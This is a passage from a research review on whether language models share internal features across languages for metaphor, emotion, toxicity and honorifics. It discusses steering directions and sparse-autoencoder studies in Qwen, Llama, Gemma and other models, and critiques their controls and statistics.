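The wrong figures of speech gave almost three quarters of the gain. The right figure did about 5 points better in the two Qwen models, while the results barely differed in Llama and Ministral. For Chinese metaphor, the wrong figures did 7 to 9 points better than the right one in three of the four models.

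Much of what transfers is therefore more general than metaphor or irony. It could be figurative language in general, or writing that is livelier than an image caption. It could even be informal register, because the English and Bengali examples of irony are tweets, and subtracting captions from tweets leaves a difference in casualness as well as irony. The researchers note that their directions may reflect genre and register.

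A small pilot shows that genre alone cannot explain why metaphor directions work across languages. DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with about the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." The researchers used 50 pairs in each language to build new directions for Qwen3-8B. The English direction raised the share of Chinese outputs with a metaphor from 49% to 83%, and the Chinese direction raised the share in English from 30% to 83%.

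When the researchers steered each language with random directions, the rate of figurative language mostly stayed near the unsteered level, which made the intended directions look specific. Only the wrong-figure test, which used directions for related concepts, showed that they were not. This matters for slang because the slang experiments have a control with random features but none with related concepts.

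Metaphor is one of those related concepts. *Fire*, *bomb* and *tinplate* all have figurative meanings in the slang sentences and mostly literal ones in the comparison sentences. If Gemma has a shared representation of figurative language, as these four models seem to, some features in the slang core could be part of it. Testing the core features on formal metaphors would help separate figurative language from slang.

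### Emotion

Emotion is the other main rival explanation for the slang features, and there is good reason to expect emotion features to be shared, since speakers of every language talk about fear and joy. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for emotion features in English and Chinese, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They began with 26 emotions and, for each, collected every SAE feature that was active on its name or on any of up to ten closely associated words, such as *joyful* for *joy*.

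They then tried to predict how people rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for pleasantness and intensity of feeling. Features that appeared in both the English and Chinese collections predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and significantly better than features in neither collection. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Pleasantness was easier to predict than intensity.

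This fits a mixture of shared and language-specific representation, but the shared set is too large to be strong evidence about emotion in particular. At layer 9 of Gemma, the English collection has 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947, each about half of a dictionary of 16,384. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,000 features. Thousands of features active on common words could predict many properties of words, and the comparison group is weak because it contains only features that were inactive on all the emotion words. A better comparison would use equally large sets of features active on words unrelated to emotion.

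The same researchers steered both models towards six basic emotions, and the target emotion became stronger as they increased the steering strength. But they built a separate direction for each language, so this doesn't test transfer between languages.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used whole vectors instead of SAE features. In their artificial data, each neutral sentence appears in several emotional versions, so the versions differ mainly in emotion. They used this data to find each emotion's average position inside Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, then compared these positions with those from human-written text in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French.

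The match was almost as close for non-English data as for English. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the average cosine between matching emotions was 0.93 for the English data and 0.94 for the non-English data. The largest gap was in the base version of OLMo, with 0.88 and 0.83. These averages cover only matching emotions, so they don't show how much lower the cosine is between different emotions, such as anger and joy. The texts also differ in genre and period, since the German set consists of plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and the Spanish set consists of tweets.

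They also trained a small network to shift the model's internal state so that, when asked about a text, the model would name a chosen emotion:

| Model | English, before and after | Other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 9% to 83% | 8% to 84% |
| OLMo 2 | 11% to 91% | 11% to 86% |
| Ministral | 10% to 91% | 11% to 79% |

Results were weakest in Hindi, where the rate still rose by about 50 points. Since the researchers trained the network to raise the probability of the emotion's name, it may have learned to output that word whatever the text said. The cosines are more relevant evidence for a shared representation, while the steering mainly shows that the same intervention works in several languages.

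*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) derives steering directions from lists of positive and negative words and tests them in 11 languages. In Gemma 3, directions built from several languages' lists consistently worked better than English-only ones in languages with less training data. As with figurative language, averaging a direction over several languages seems to make it less specific to any one of them.

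These results make it more likely that an enthusiasm feature in the slang core would transfer to German or Thai, as a register feature would.

### Toxicity

Toxic language is socially loaded in a different way, and much of it is slang. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same instruction-tuned Gemma model and the same family of SAEs as the slang study. They added up each feature's activation over a text and reduced each total to a yes or no. They then trained a simple classifier to predict toxicity from these values in one language, tested it on another, and compared the result with a classifier trained on the test language.

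They also listed the 20 features that mattered most to the classifier in each language. The last column converts the published overlap scores into approximate numbers of shared features:

| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the same language | Top-20 features shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.903 | 0.973 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.792 | 0.928 | 7 |
| German | 0.722 | 0.941 | 3 |
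| Chinese | 0.599 | 0.858 | 3 |

Classifiers trained on the target language always outperformed the one trained on English, by 7 points for Russian and 26 for Chinese. Transfer from English was better for languages that share more top features with it, although four languages are too few to establish a pattern. Relatedness doesn't explain the order, since German is more closely related to English than Russian is.

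The low overlap in top features didn't prevent useful transfer into Russian. The classifier uses every feature in the dictionary, so it can combine many weaker shared features. This resembles the slang results, where features outside a language's own top 20 still changed formality in that language.

Some of the drop in the other languages may come from differences in the labels or the texts rather than from how the model represents toxicity. Scores hardly changed when the researchers used English translations of the texts (0.602 for Chinese), although translation should have helped if language were the main obstacle. Annotators in different countries may have applied different standards, or the Chinese texts may have been toxic in ways that the English ones were not. Translation can also soften an insult, which would hide some of the benefit. Having speakers of each language rate texts with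 the same meaning would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

These tests show only what the features can detect, since none of them removed or added a feature while the model wrote.

### Politeness and honorifics in what models write

Most work on politeness measures behaviour. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer better when people ask politely. Its corpus, PLUM, contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five styles: friendly requests ("could you please"), apologies for the bother, bare commands, blunt challenges and open condescension. Five models answered each prompt after a polite conversation, after a rude one and with no earlier conversation, which gave 22,500 answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, such as coherence and readability.

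The abstract describes a different best style for each language: courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The statistical tests support only part of this:

| Language | Effect of the prompt's style | Effect of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | Not significant (p = 0.211) | Significant (p = 0.019), better after a polite one |
| Hindi | Not significant (p = 0.485) | Not significant (p = 0.392) |
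| Spanish | Significant (p = 0.001), better when blunt | Not significant (p = 0.247) |

In Spanish, blunt prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones. The researchers attribute this to a Spanish preference for direct speech, but they tested each language separately. A significant effect in Spanish and a non-significant one in English do not show that the two languages differ. Showing that would require a single test on all the data. Several measures, including the readability formula and the grammar model, were designed for English and may be inaccurate for Spanish and Hindi, so the lower scores in those languages are hard to interpret.

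Honorifics offer a clearer behavioural measure, because the grammar forces a choice. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in respectful Hindi and *vaha chikitsak hai* in plain Hindi. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles and found honorific forms for the subject in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. GPT-4o labelled the articles and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a Hindi sample but only 85% of a Bengali one, so the exact size of the gap between the languages is uncertain.

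In both Bengali and Hindi, famous people and gods tend to receive honorifics, while children and notorious people tend not to. Being a man makes an honorific more likely in both languages, but being a woman makes one somewhat more likely in Bengali and less likely in Hindi. For example, the Bengali article on Malala Yousafzai uses honorific forms for her, while the Hindi article uses plain ones.

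The researchers then had six language models write short paragraphs about people with the same kinds of attributes, either directly in Hindi or Bengali or by writing in English first and translating their own text. The models' rates varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4o wrote in English first, it used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi paragraphs about named subjects, well below the rate on Wikipedia. English verbs don't mark this kind of respect, so the model had to infer it from the content. The researchers also conclude that most models use honorifics in Bengali more often than Wikipedia does, but their comparison swaps the Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia rates. The true Bengali rate is almost nine percentage points higher than the one they used, so some of the apparent excess may disappear.

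### Why different behaviour doesn't rule out shared features

It is tempting to conclude that a model has separate representations of respect for Hindi and Bengali because it behaves differently in the two. That doesn't follow. A model could compute how much respect a person is due with one shared feature and then apply a different threshold in each language. Let $f$ be the strength of such a feature, and let the probability of an honorific in language $L$ be

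$$P_L = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2f + b_L)}}$$

where $b_L$ is a language's general readiness to use honorifics. With invented values of 0 for Bengali and −1.5 for Hindi, the same feature gives:

| Strength of the shared feature | Bengali honorifics | Hindi honorifics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% |

The two languages behave differently at every strength of the feature, even though the model uses it in the same way for both. Explaining the differences in honorifics for women takes slightly more, such as a link from gender to honorifics that exists in Hindi and not in Bengali, but the model could still have a common feature for respect. Two separate features could also produce identical behaviour, so rates of honorifics or scores for answers cannot establish whether the languages share a feature. An intervention can test this directly, because strengthening a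 shared feature should raise the rate of honorifics in both languages.

The same reasoning applies to Bengali, which is a poor target for figurative language. In Qwen3-8B, directions from other languages raised the English rate from 10.2% to 26.0%. An equal shift on the scale used in the formula would raise the Bengali rate from 1.1% to only about 3.3%, because it starts so low. The observed rate was 0.6%, so the low starting point explains some of the difference from English but not why Bengali's rate did not rise.

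A search found no study that tests whether a model's feature or direction for honorifics in one language works in another. The nearest result is from Andrylie and colleagues, who found Korean-specific features in a small Llama model, including one for politeness endings at layer 9 and one for honorifics at layer 10. Their method keeps only features that are active in nearly all of a language's examples, so it would reject a feature that was active only on polite sentences, unless nearly all the text was polite. These two features may therefore respond to Korean verb endings in general, and they don't show whether the model has a wider concept of respect.

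Honorifics would be an unusually good test of the English-anchored hub because English has no equivalent verb forms. Researchers could derive a direction from pairs of Korean or Japanese sentences that differ only in the politeness of the ending, then use it to steer Hindi. If the Hindi verbs changed from plain to respectful while the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the model would have a shared representation of respect that English grammar could not have supplied. A failure would be less informative because Hindi honorifics in these articles depend on the person being described, whereas Korean and Japanese endings depend mainly on the person being addressed.
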